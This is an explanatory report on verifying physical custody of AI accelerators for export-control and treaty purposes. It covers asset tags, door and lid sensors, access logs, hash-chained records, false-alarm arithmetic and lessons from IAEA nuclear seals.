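# Physical custody verification of AI accelerators: asset tags, door sensors and access logs

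## What a custody check of AI chips has to show

Physical custody verification of AI accelerators is the practice of checking where these processors are and who physically controls them at a given time. The party with custody might not own the processors or be the one computing on them. Most of the tools have long been used in warehouses and weapons inspection: labels, seals, door sensors, records of who opened which door, and in-person counts. Data centre owners use them to guard against theft. Governments and chipmakers are interested in them because US law restricts where the most capable processors may go, and because some researchers have proposed AI treaties that would depend on knowing where the chips are.

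An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need, such as Nvidia's H100. People in the trade usually call these chips GPUs, after the graphics processors they descend from. A server is the computer that holds the accelerators, usually eight of them, and a rack is the cabinet that holds the servers. Racks and servers often carry an asset tag, a label or radio tag with an identifier that the owner attaches, and the server also has its manufacturer's serial number. According to a customer guide from NVIDIA (2023), every Nvidia GPU also has a printed serial number with a bar code. Reading that label normally means opening the server, but software can report the number too, either through Nvidia's command-line tool nvidia-smi or through the server's management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the machine. The NVIDIA manual for nvidia-smi lists three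 other ways to identify a chip. The index is the chip's place in the driver's numbering and may change. The UUID is a long identifier meant to be unique to the chip. The PCI bus ID is the address of the chip's connection inside that server, so a replacement chip in the same slot can have the same ID.

The location of AI chips matters because of US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has widened, unevenly, since October 2022; Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a short history. By the autumn of 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, and to send them anywhere if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country on a restricted list. In January 2026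 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the licence list because of their risk of diversion, meaning the transfer of hardware to a place or user that the rules do not allow. It exempts recipients with a US parent if the exporter files reports. It also requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre, whatever its country, that supplies large amounts of computing to companies from countries on the restricted list. An exporter therefore has to know where the hardware is, who holds it and whom it serves.

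### An example hall

The example hall is an invented data hall with 250 racks, four servers in each rack and eight accelerators in each server, for a total of 1,000 servers and 8,000 accelerators.

The example hall's layout of four eight-GPU servers per rack is ordinary. A white paper from the server manufacturer Supermicro (2025) describes a basic cluster of 32 such servers in eight air-cooled racks, plus a rack for networking equipment, which the example hall's count leaves out. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* also puts four of the company's B300 servers in a rack and gives the power draw as about 56 kilowatts per rack, so 250 such racks would need about 14 megawatts. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* allows for one, two or four H100 servers per rack, and the liquid-cooled version of the Supermicro cluster fits eight. The same 1,000 servers could thus stand behind 125 to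 1,000 rack doors. The density determines how many accelerators one unexplained door opening puts in doubt: 32 in the example hall, 64 in the densest arrangement and eight in the sparsest.

### Five claims that sound like one

Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls assume that someone can confirm who uses a chip after the sale and notice diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that there is no real way to locate a chip once it has left the port, and that in-person inspections "don't really happen". Burga advocates electronic location checks and is summarizing the situation, not reporting a count of inspections.

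Suppose, though, that somebody does check. The operator, meaning the party that holds the hardware and usually runs the sensors and logs, hands over a list of 1,000 servers. The verifier, which might be a manufacturer, an export-control agency or a treaty inspector, wants proof. If the visit goes well, everyone will probably say that the chips are there. That could mean any of the following:

1. Presence: an item with this label is in the hall.
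2. Authenticity: it is the genuine item to which the label belongs.
3. Completeness: every item on the declared list is in the hall.
4. Continuity: no item has left since the last check.
5. Use: the declared party is using the hardware, and using it for itself or for the customers it has declared.

An inspector can easily check whether servers are present by walking along the racks with a scanner and ticking off their tag numbers, but the scan only establishes where each sticker or radio tag is. A dummy server, a non-working replica put in place of a real one, passes this check if it has the right label. The allegations in the Super Micro case concern dummies of this kind.

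To confirm that a chip is authentic, the inspector has to check more than the label on the case. The inspector can open the server and compare the serial numbers on the boards, or switch it on and request an attestation, a statement of the chip's identity and configuration that the chip signs with a secret cryptographic key. Copying the label is not enough to forge that signature. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) note that the H100 has such a key, but that nobody outside Nvidia can be sure how well the company has protected it. Anyone who extracts the key can make another device sign as that chip.

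An inspector may see a correct label on a machine while the valid signature on his screen comes over the network from a genuine chip in another country. The check therefore has to show that the label and the signature belong to the same machine. For example, the inspector can plug a cable into that machine, or use a location ping, a timed challenge whose reply delay limits how far away the chip can be. Proving that a chip is authentic does not by itself prevent diversion. Scott Best of the chip-security firm Rambus notes in Semiconductor Engineering that buyers have long wanted to know that a chip is authentic and how it reached them, whereas someone who flies a system to a forbidden country is happy to have the authentic chip and does not care about its paperwork.

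To show completeness, a custody check has to account for the whole list, and a few good scans are only weak evidence of that. Under Scher and Thiergart's low-tech scheme, countries declare their data centres, count the AI chips in them and keep a registry. Inspectors then confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is present. A random sample is much more likely to detect a large loss than a small one. If ten of the 1,000 servers in the example hall are missing and the inspector checks 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is about 40 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the inspector must check about 260 servers, a quarter of the hall. These figures assume that the inspector can tell when a server is missing. If ten dummies fill the gaps and the inspector only scans labels, the chance of detection is zero at any sample size, so the sample is only as reliable as the authenticity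 check on each item. Even a full count would not reveal a server that the operator never declared.

Continuity means that the chips stayed in place between visits, and two correct counts do not establish it. If a rack of 32 accelerators leaves the day after one inspection and returns twelve weeks later, just before the next, both counts will be correct even though somebody has had the accelerators for 2,016 hours, or about 64,500 accelerator-hours of computing. Evidence of continuity therefore has to be collected between visits, through door-sensor records, camera footage or a seal. A seal is a device meant to show that something has been opened, not necessarily to prevent it.

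Physical evidence is least helpful for verifying how the chips are used. Every server can be genuine and in its place while a company on another continent rents the whole hall remotely. Until November 2026, a custody check could perhaps leave this problem to others. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the new rule, chips already installed abroad can need a fresh authorisation because their use has changed, even if they have not moved. The relevant evidence is commercial. Exporters are expected to obtain and keep records of how the data centre vets its customers, including who owns or controls them, and to treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign. Billing records also help because cloud providers already log the types of accelerators they allocate and the hours each customer uses, though Ansari notes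 that such data cover only one provider's business.

Politicians tend to ask for less than this. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren calling for a tag on every chip that leaves the United States, so that officials can tell which country it goes to. A tag that worked perfectly would show which country a chip is in, but not who is using it remotely.

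### The first count and the time after it

Completeness and continuity both depend on a baseline inventory, the first verified list of items and identifiers, against which the verifier compares every later check. Continuity of knowledge, a term from nuclear safeguards, is unbroken evidence that nobody has moved, swapped or opened an item between two inspections. Scher and Thiergart describe the same two steps as locating the chips at some initial point and then making sure they stay under monitoring.

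Later checks preserve errors in the baseline. If a manufacturer shipped 1,040 servers to the operator of the example hall and the operator declared only 1,000, every count for the next five years can match the declared list without revealing the other 40 servers, which hold 320 accelerators. Only a list from outside the hall exposes the difference. Such a list is feasible for new chips because, by the count Scher and Thiergart use, fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones, and a registry could track each chip from there. Existing chips are harder to list. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that millions of relevant chips were already in circulation and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally.

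Continuity of knowledge saves the verifier from starting again each time. While the evidence is unbroken, a server that was genuine in March is still genuine in June, and nobody needs to open it. If there is a gap in the evidence, the verifier has to recheck every server the gap affects. That means four servers if one rack's door sensor fails for a night and nothing else covers that rack, or all 1,000 if the only camera over the hall fails. Searching for stolen or diverted chips afterwards is a poor substitute, because they have few physical features that distinguish them from other computers at a distance.

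Chipmakers have sometimes relied on employees to maintain continuous custody. Semiconductor Engineering describes employees who watched a production run, travelled with the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. The article calls the method expensive and open to abuse. It is also clearly impractical for chips that stay in a customer's building for years.

### Who makes the evidence, and who might fake it

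The same kind of record can be strong evidence or nearly worthless, depending on who could have altered it before the verifier saw it. An access log, which records which credential opened each door and when, is usually stored on the operator's own computer, where the operator could edit it. Footage is much harder for the operator to edit if the verifier installed the camera and the camera signs the footage itself. Even this is an intermediate case, because the camera is in the operator's building and uses the operator's electricity.

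| Claim | Evidence the operator produces | Evidence the verifier controls |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Asset list; staff scans of tags | Inspector's own scan, on a date the inspector chooses |
| Authenticity | Printout of chip serial numbers from software | Opened case; signed reply over the inspector's own cable |
| Completeness | Full inventory of the hall | Sample that the verifier draws; comparison with shipping records from the manufacturer |
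| Continuity | Door-sensor records and access logs | Seals and cameras that the verifier installs and reads |
| Use | Contracts, billing records, customer vetting files | Very little at the rack; the verifier's own network measurements or enquiries among customers |

Operator evidence is available around the clock at almost no extra cost. Ansari observes that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot monitor continuously. Most practical schemes therefore combine the two, and whether a combination is good enough depends on whom the verifier suspects.

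The industry designed locks and door sensors on enclosures (the server case, rack cabinet or locked cage around the accelerators) to protect against outside thieves. In this case, the operator and the verifier both want theft to be detected. The thief does not control the logs, and the operator has every reason to keep them accurate and report the loss, so the operator's own records are good evidence.

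A dishonest employee has a valid badge. If the badge belongs to a night-shift technician, a log entry showing that it opened a rack at two in the morning looks like maintenance. The employee may also know which cameras are broken, or have permission to correct the inventory. Management is still honest in this case, so it can use ordinary remedies such as having someone else keep the log, requiring two people to be present when a rack is opened, and having another department do the count.

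Those remedies fail when the operator is dishonest, because the same management controls the people at the rack and the department that does the counting. It can write the access log after the event, set up dummies before an announced visit, and choose which door the inspector walks through. Evidence that only the operator has handled therefore deserves almost no weight, however detailed it is. Export-control agencies and treaty inspectors are mostly concerned with this kind of operator. Scher and Thiergart go further and assume the operator is backed by a state prepared to spend billions of dollars on deceiving inspectors, though the approaches they describe may still need that state's cooperation. They require that lying be hard to do without getting caught.

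Ansari sorts adversaries differently, into commercial actors, non-state groups and states, which ranks them by resources. For custody records, the adversary's position matters at least as much, since a small company that runs its own door system can falsify a log that a foreign intelligence service would have to break into. It can also be hard to tell afterwards who was responsible. An operator that has secretly sold 40 servers can report a burglary or blame the night technician, and a cut seal looks the same whether the operator, a burglar or the technician took them.

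## How tags, door sensors and credential logs record custody of a server rack

One rack in the example hall holds four servers and 32 accelerators behind a front door and a rear door. Suppose it is well equipped, with a barcode and a radio tag on each server, a sensor on each door, a switch under each server's lid, a badge reader on the lock and a camera over the aisle. Each device detects a small physical event rather than custody itself, and a person or program infers something about the servers from that event.

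| Device | Physical event | Usual inference |
|---|---|---|
| Printed barcode | Someone scans the label | The server is in the rack |
| Passive radio tag | The tag answers a nearby reader | The server is in the rack |
| Active radio tag | A receiver picks up the tag's broadcast | The server is in the room |
| Door contact | A magnet on the door moves away from a switch on the frame | Someone opened the rack |
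| Case-intrusion switch | The server's lid lifts off a switch | Someone could reach the parts inside |
| Card or biometric reader | The reader accepts a card or fingerprint | The enrolled person opened the door |
| Camera | The lens captures the scene in the aisle | The person did what the footage seems to show |

### Labels and radio tags

A barcode produces a record only when someone scans it at close range with a clear line of sight. The record contains the barcode's number, the time and usually the scanner or its user. UpGuard's *PE-20*, a guide from a security-software vendor, recommends barcodes as a cheap way to take periodic inventories but notes that they do not provide continuous monitoring.

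A passive radio tag has no battery, so it draws power from the reader's signal to send back its number, typically over a few metres for the tags that companies put on equipment. An active tag has a battery and broadcasts its number at intervals, often over tens of metres. For both, the system stores the tag number, the time and which antenna picked up the signal. UpGuard puts the precision of Bluetooth beacons, a common kind of active tag, at room level, which is too coarse to tell one rack from the next.

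Metal makes radio tags unreliable in a rack. An ordinary tag stuck flat on a steel case may not respond, because the metal disturbs its antenna, so tags made for metal equipment have a spacer behind the antenna. Steel doors and neighbouring servers also block or reflect the signal. A reader in the aisle may miss a tag behind a closed door, and a reader inside the rack may pick up a tag from the next rack. A missed read is therefore weak evidence that a server is gone, and even a successful read leaves some doubt about where the server is. Readers at the exits of the hall detect tags more reliably, because servers pass them one at a time and in the open.

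The strictest security rules may exclude radio tags. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of rules for AI data centres that must withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. The draft bans wireless devices from the most protected areas. It also requires racks that process the most sensitive models to have shielded enclosures that weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Common passive tags work at about 900 megahertz and Bluetooth tags at 2.4 gigahertz, both well inside that range. An operator who followed the draft would have to use barcodes, or wired strips that read a tag by contact in each slot, and could end up with less detailed tag records in the most protected areas than elsewhere.

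### Door contacts and lid switches

The industry body DMTF publishes Redfish, a standard format for reporting the condition of servers and racks over a network. In its 2025.3 release, a door can be reported as closed, closed and locked, open, or open with the lock engaged. A program that checks only the lock would treat a door in the last state as secure. Redfish also allows an authorised user to change the lock setting over the network, so a door can be opened without anyone presenting a badge. The standard has entries only for a front door and a rear door, so any removable side panels need their own sensors.

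The switch under a server's lid reports to the server's management controller. Redfish has three values for it: normal, hardware intrusion (a door, lock or similar mechanism is in an insecure state) and tampering detected. In automatic mode, the value returns to normal once the lid is back on. In manual mode, a warning stays until a user clears it. OpenBMC, open-source software for management controllers, uses automatic mode by default, according to *Chassis.Intrusion*, Ly's note on a change to its code.

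That default can hide an opening. If a monitoring program checks the switch every five minutes and a technician has the lid off for three, the checks before and after may both return "normal". Only a separate event log would record the opening. In manual mode, the sensor keeps reporting the opening until someone resets it, but anyone with the right permission can do that over the network. Some machines have no working switch. In an example from the hardware maker AVerMedia, the sensor's value is "None", which is not one of the three values that Redfish defines.

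Door contacts and lid switches also detect different losses. Taking a whole server out of the rack requires opening the door but not the lid, while exchanging an accelerator inside the server requires opening both. Once the server loses power, its management controller stops reporting, so the lid switch is useful only if a battery-powered circuit records the opening.

Some of the location and identity information that management software reports is text that somebody typed in. DMTF describes the Redfish asset tag as user-assigned, and it is writable. So is the link that identifies which rack contains a server. Retrieving the correct asset tags over the network therefore confirms only that the database fields have the expected contents.

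### Badges and cameras

A card reader identifies only the card, while a fingerprint reader ties the record more closely to the person who unlocked the door, though someone else may have done the work. Boston University requires electronic locks with multifactor authentication at its data centres, meaning at least two proofs of identity, such as a card and a code. Coram AI, which has a commercial interest because it sells access-control systems, says common failures at the cabinet include staff sharing physical keys, leaving cabinets unlocked during maintenance, and opening them without creating a log entry.

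A camera is the only device on this rack that can record someone carrying a server away. It cannot show which chips are inside a closed case, and its footage is useful only if someone looks at it. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards institute NIST, calls for organisations that choose video surveillance to review the recordings at intervals they set. It does not require anyone to watch live video.

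### Matching the records to one another

NIST recommends that organisations correlate logs from different systems with one another and with records of physical access. For a rack, the natural starting point is the door contact, because it reacts whether or not the person used a badge. A reviewer, or more likely a program, can then work through each opening:

1. Find the credential that the lock accepted just before the door opened.
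2. Find a work order that names this person, this rack and this period.
3. Compare the tags read before the opening with the tags read after it. Do the same with the serial numbers that the servers and accelerators report electronically.
4. For anything that has disappeared or appeared, find the approved removal or delivery record.

An opening that fails any of these steps needs an explanation. If no credential was logged, someone may have used a mechanical key or unlocked the door over the network, or the sensor may be faulty. If a tag disappeared while every door stayed shut, the likely causes are a dead tag, a missed read or a panel without a sensor. The reviewer should also start from the work orders and check each one for a matching opening. If nobody opened the rack for a repair, the repair probably did not happen, which matters a good deal if the same order allowed a part to leave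 the building.

NIST's examples of suspicious access include visits outside normal hours, repeated visits to unusual areas, unusually long visits and visits out of sequence. Checking for visits outside normal hours is of limited use in a hall where technicians work through the night.

### One server leaves the example hall

Suppose server 467 is the third of four servers in rack 117. A work order allows a technician to replace its power supply between 02:00 and 03:00, but not to remove the server. The rack's tag reader takes a reading every half hour.

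| Time | Record | What it establishes, if true |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | Reader detects tags 465 to 468 | All four tags are in or near the rack |
| 02:13:58 | Lock accepts the technician's badge | Someone presented that badge |
| 02:14:03 | Front door contact: open | The door moved |
| 02:17:20 | Server 467's management controller stops answering | The server lost power or its network connection |
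| 02:29:41 | Front door contact: closed | The door is back in place |
| 02:30:00 | Reader detects tags 465, 466 and 468 | Tag 467 is out of range or unreadable |
| 02:36:12 | Reader at the loading dock detects tag 467 | The tag has reached the dock |
| 02:36:40 | Dock door contact: open | The dock door moved |

The credential and work order both match. The management controller's loss of contact isn't suspicious by itself either, since a technician may well unplug a server to work on it. The first mismatch comes at 02:30, when tag 467 is missing, and the second at 02:36, when the tag turns up at the dock without a removal approval. If the software compares records as they arrive, guards have a little over six minutes to respond before the tag reaches the dock. The SL5 draft limits the response time for an intrusion alarm to five or 15 minutes, depending on how the sensitive material is stored.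 Only the five-minute limit would be short enough here. If the operator reconciles its records once a day, the lorry will have left long before the operator finds the mismatches.

The verifier can conclude from these records that the server probably left the rack between 02:17:20 and 02:29:41 and went out through the dock with its eight accelerators. The records don't show where it went next. An authorised repair would produce the same records plus an approval for the removal, so the verifier can tell a theft from a repair here only by that approval, which the operator writes.

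### Clocks, chained logs and copies

Matching door openings to credentials works only if the clocks agree. If the badge system's clock is two minutes slow, it records the technician's 02:13:58 badge read as 02:11:58, and a program that looks for a credential in the 30 seconds before each opening misses it. The program may instead pick out a colleague who unlocked the neighbouring rack, if that badge read was recorded within the 30 seconds. NIST tells organisations to record times in Coordinated Universal Time or with a known offset from it, and to decide how closely their clocks must agree. It gives tens or hundreds of milliseconds as examples. For doors and badges, agreement to within a second is probably enough.

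The other worry is that somebody edits the log later. A hash-chained log makes that detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives the same string. Each new entry in the log is hashed together with the previous hash:

hash 5 = H(hash 4, entry 5)

Changing entry 5 therefore changes hash 5, which changes hash 6, and so on to the end of the log. But an operator who holds the entire log can change an entry and recompute every later hash. The chain reveals the change only if the verifier already has one of the original later hashes. If the operator sends the newest hash at the end of every hour, it can no longer alter the 02:30 tag reading undetected after 03:00. If it sends one a day, it may have almost 24 hours to alter a reading undetected.

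A digital signature shows which key signed a log entry, so its value as evidence depends on where the key is kept. If the key is on the operator's log server, a dishonest operator could sign false entries. A door controller that signs its own messages gives better evidence, because staff at the log server cannot alter those messages without being detected. Controllers can also number their messages and send one every minute, even when nothing happens. A missing number then shows that a message was lost or deleted, and if the messages stop, anyone checking the log knows not to assume that the door stayed closed.

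NIST has an optional control for regularly moving logs to a different system from the one that produced them, but the same organisation can run both systems. To guard against a dishonest operator, the verifier needs to hold a copy. If the operator sends only hashes of the logs instead, employees' names and work schedules stay private until the verifier asks for the log for a particular hour. But the operator can then claim to have lost that log, and the verifier cannot recover it from the hash.

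Chaining log entries can reveal later edits, but it can't establish that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If a technician lends a colleague his badge, the lock sends a correctly signed message with the wrong person's name in it, and the chain preserves the mistake.

### How often people open the racks

AI servers fail too often for every rack opening to deserve an investigation. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 63 servers with 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators. At the same rate, the 1,000 servers of the example hall would have about 147 failures in 30 days. The paper also cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, most of them due to hardware. At that rate, 8,000 accelerators would have about 114 interruptions a month.

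Many of these failures do not require a visit to the rack. Ten of Lablup's 17 had error codes for which Nvidia prescribes restarting the program, resetting the chip or rebooting the server, which staff can normally do remotely. The other seven were unreachable machines and problems such as slow performance. Even if all seven had needed a visit, the same rate in the example hall would mean about 60 visits a month.

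*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM figure that is more relevant to a custody check. IBM reports hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates are a share of servers, 20 to 50 servers would fail each month in the example hall. Outsiders would then have a legitimate reason to be at the racks, on a timetable the operator does not fully control. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a cluster that ran jobs on roughly 1,700 to 2,100 accelerators, identifies the schedules of external repair services as the main limit on how quickly servers return to work.

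Door openings are probably also concentrated in a few racks. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times staff withheld a server from jobs. Staff don't always withhold a server because its hardware is broken, but a troublesome server is likely to attract repeated visits, which NIST treats as suspicious.

Failures also lead operators to keep spare servers. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, used two and a half years of error data to estimate that large systems would need 5 to 20 per cent more capacity to absorb accelerator failures, or 50 to 200 extra servers for a hall that needs 1,000 working ones. A missing spare is harder to detect than a missing busy server because no job crashes when it disappears. If it was switched off, it can be gone for weeks before anyone needs it.

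### Ten false alarms for every removal

Assume that authorised staff open racks in the example hall 500 times a month, or twice per rack. This is well above the number of failures because one repair can take several openings, and staff also open racks for cabling, cooling and upgrades. Assume also that 2 per cent of these openings have no matching work order, because somebody forgot to file it or typed the wrong rack number, and that there is one unauthorised removal a month, also without a work order.

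The program then flags 500 × 0.02 = 10 innocent openings a month and one real removal, so about 9 per cent of its alarms are genuine. One removal a month is a high rate of theft. If there were one a year, there would be 120 innocent alarms for each real one, and fewer than 1 per cent of alarms would be genuine. If the ten innocent openings each month are all at different racks, the custody of 320 accelerators, or 4 per cent of the hall, is in doubt. Staff can resolve most of these cases by checking footage or serial numbers, but they have to do so every month, and people tend to check less carefully after 120 innocent alarms in a row.

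Adding the tags can reduce false alarms. Suppose the reader misses a tag after 5 per cent of openings, independently of whether the work order is missing. If the program raises an alarm only when both the work order and a tag are missing, false alarms fall from ten a month to one every two months. However, this rule would not have raised an alarm for server 467, which had a work order. To catch such a case, the program must raise an alarm for every missing tag, which adds about 25 false alarms a month. The operator can reduce them by reading the tags again or waiting for the server to come back online, if it can accept the delay.

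These calculations assume an honest operator. A dishonest one can write a work order for the removal so that the opening is not listed as unexplained. The error rate gives the verifier a modest check on this. With 500 openings in a month and an independent 2 per cent chance of a paperwork error at each, the probability of no errors is about one in 24,000. An error-free log from a busy hall may mean that the operator is unusually careful, or that someone edited the log before handing it over.

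### What existing standards ask for

NIST's catalogue covers most of the devices described here, but the organisation decides which doors and components its requirements apply to, and how often. The SL5 draft, a preliminary version dated March 2026 and published in May, uses NIST's text but makes some of the requirements much stricter.

| Subject | NIST catalogue | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Check authorisation at chosen doors, keep access logs, escort visitors (PE-3) | Two authorised people present at all times in the most protected areas; everyone else under constant escort; interlocking doors at every entrance and exit |
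| Monitoring | Review access logs at chosen intervals (PE-6); alarms and cameras as further options | Sensors at all perimeter entry points, motion detection inside, a response within 5 or 15 minutes |
| Movement of equipment | Authorise and record chosen components that enter or leave (PE-16); track chosen assets (PE-20) | No addition to these two controls |
| Tampering | Detect or prevent tampering with chosen components, for example with seals (PE-3(5)) | Purchase contracts that specify tamper protection and attestation; tests on a sample of accelerators before acceptance |

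PE-16 and PE-20 matter most for custody, and NIST links both to CM-8, a separate control on keeping an inventory. NIST also describes optional security checks at the perimeter to detect the removal of components, and suggests that organisations consider how random these checks should be. In the timeline above, such a check at the dock would have stopped server 467 even without the tags.

The catalogue leaves some details to each organisation, so two operators can both follow it and produce very different evidence. Boston University's rules require approval before equipment leaves and a review of visitor logs every quarter. Quarterly review may be reasonable for a university, but it is slow for checking continuity of custody. A rack could leave and return twelve weeks later, as in the earlier example, before anyone examined the visitor log for the day it left.

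Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft to stop spies from stealing AI models and other secrets, so it is very strict about people and radio signals but adds nothing on equipment movements. They describe it as partial and expect later versions to add most controls from existing high-security standards. Two-person rules and constant escorts would make it much harder for one employee to remove a server, but not much harder for dishonest management to do so.

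### Gaps that remain in a well-run rack

Authorised repairs make a baseline inventory out of date even if every sensor works, every opening has a work order and the operator is honest. If 2 per cent of servers fail each month at random and each repair replaces a part, about 22 per cent of the servers will contain at least one new part after a year. At 5 per cent a month, the figure is 46 per cent. The real share is probably lower, because the same few servers tend to fail repeatedly and some repairs replace nothing. A verifier who compares accelerator serial numbers with a year-old list should therefore expect many mismatches from authorised repairs.

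When a technician replaces an accelerator reported as faulty, the old part is a bigger problem for the verifier than the new one. It leaves the building with full approval to go back to the vendor, and the operator's records end at the dock. Only the recipient can confirm whether the chip arrived and was really faulty, so the verifier needs a receipt from the manufacturer for the same serial number. The verifier also needs evidence that the new part is authentic. NIST's *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (2026) describes an event where presenters from Google and Microsoft argued that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic and cannot do so alone.

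Shared credentials weaken the link between a record and a person. Two technicians on a night shift may use one badge because the other badge has stopped working, and log analysis will not reliably reveal it. Biometric readers and cameras help, as does replacing broken badges quickly, which is cheaper than either.

Sensors also fail. If the door sensors on each rack work 99 per cent of the time, on average 2.5 of the 250 racks, holding 80 accelerators, are unmonitored at any moment. Many sensors may well fail at once, since one network switch can serve a whole row. NIST requires an alert when logging fails but leaves any further response to the organisation. Its examples include overwriting the oldest records and no longer creating new ones. Either might be acceptable to an operator who wants to keep the computers running, but both leave the verifier with a gap in the custody record.

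Finally, the tag is on the case, not the accelerators, so a dummy server with the right tag would produce the same tag records. The lid switch and the serial numbers that the chips report are supposed to cover this weakness, but the switch may be missing or may reset itself, and the operator's own software collects the serial numbers. A seal across the lid would link the tag to the contents more reliably, if nobody could replace it without leaving a trace.

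## What nuclear safeguards show about seals and tags

Nuclear inspectors have more than fifty years of experience with the kind of seal that could link a server's tag to the accelerators inside it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and calls these checks safeguards. Its inspectors have to work in facilities whose operators or governments may want to deceive them. Custody of AI chips is also hardest to verify under these conditions.

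In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and monitored 165 facilities remotely. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports more than 24,000 seals and nearly 1,400 cameras for 2025, citing a video shown at the symposium. The agency puts some of the seals on its own equipment so that tampering with it also leaves evidence.

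The basic method is accountancy, which the IAEA compares to auditing a bank. Inspectors compare a facility's records with the state's reports, then check that the material is there. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), accountancy establishes that the material is present, while seals and cameras establish that nothing has changed between inspections. For AI chips, accountancy would correspond to presence, authenticity and completeness, and seals and cameras to continuity.

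### One container from measurement to seal check

Suppose a store holds 200 steel containers of enriched uranium. The operator declares the contents of container 83, and the state reports them to the IAEA. An inspector finds the container on the list, weighs it, and measures its radiation or takes a small sample for laboratory analysis. The inspector then threads a wire through the lid and body, closes the ends of the wire inside a seal, and records the seal's number next to the container's. A camera overlooks the store.

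At the next visit, the inspector checks that the container, wire and seal are undamaged and that the seal is the one the agency fitted. If so, the earlier measurement is still valid, and the inspector usually doesn't need to open the container.

A broken seal is an anomaly but not necessarily evidence of diversion, since a forklift may have snapped the wire. ESARDA (2021), the European association for safeguards research, makes this distinction about seals and cameras in general. The agency asks the operator and the state for an explanation, reviews the footage since the last visit and, if it still has doubts, measures the contents again. If the new measurement agrees with the old one, the material is accounted for, although the agency may never learn who broke the seal.

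If the camera has failed, an intact seal still covers container 83, but if both have failed, the inspector has to measure again. For some stores the agency therefore uses two systems that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) mentions a newly approved arrangement of this kind at a dry storage facility in Brazil. It also puts the reliability of cameras, electronic seals and other field systems above 99.9 per cent, thanks to redundant equipment and preventive maintenance. This means less than one failure per thousand uses, so it is not directly comparable with the 99 per cent assumed for door sensors in the example hall, which is a share of time.

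Footage also takes a long time to review. The agency has authorised image-recognition software at seven facilities in Canada and says the software substantially reduces inspectors' review time there.

In Iran, the IAEA lost access to a whole stock of material at once. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that no material had been diverted (IAEA, 2026). *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that returning inspectors would first aim to check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing. If a seal was intact, inspectors might again be able to use a measurement made before the attacks, but a broken seal at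 a bombed site would not show whether an explosion or a person had broken it.

### Metal, optical-fibre and electronic seals

The IAEA's traditional seal is about the size of a coin. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the user closes it by snapping a copper cap onto a metal base, which secures the ends of its wire. Each seal has a number and unique markings on its inner surfaces, which the IAEA records before issuing it. At the next inspection, the inspector replaces the seal and takes the old one back to headquarters, where staff compare the markings with the record. At one time the agency distributed and verified about 16,000 of these seals a year.

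The disadvantage is that the inspector may have left the country before anyone knows whether the seal was genuine. The IAEA therefore asked for ideas for a seal that inspectors could authenticate in the field without breaking it, and that might show tampering more clearly. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes the work on a successor. By 2025 the Field Verifiable Passive Seal was gradually replacing the old design.

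| Seal | What makes it identifiable or shows an opening | Where the inspector checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Number outside, recorded markings inside | Headquarters, after removal |
| Field Verifiable Passive Seal | Features that the inspector can check in place | At the facility |
| COBRA (optical fibre) | Random pattern of cut fibre cores | At the facility |
| Electronic | Light through a fibre loop; a dated record of each opening | At the facility, or remotely if connected |

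The COBRA seal uses a cable with many optical-fibre cores instead of a wire. Closing the seal cuts some of the cores at random, so light shone through the cable produces a pattern. The inspector photographs this pattern and compares the photograph with a new one taken at the next visit.

An electronic seal monitors its fibre loop continuously and records, to the minute, when someone opens it, whereas a passive seal shows only that someone opened it between two visits. The electronic seal needs power, usually from a battery. The agency has started replacing its older electronic model with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which eight facilities in four states had by mid-2025. The agency finished designing a wireless version in 2024.

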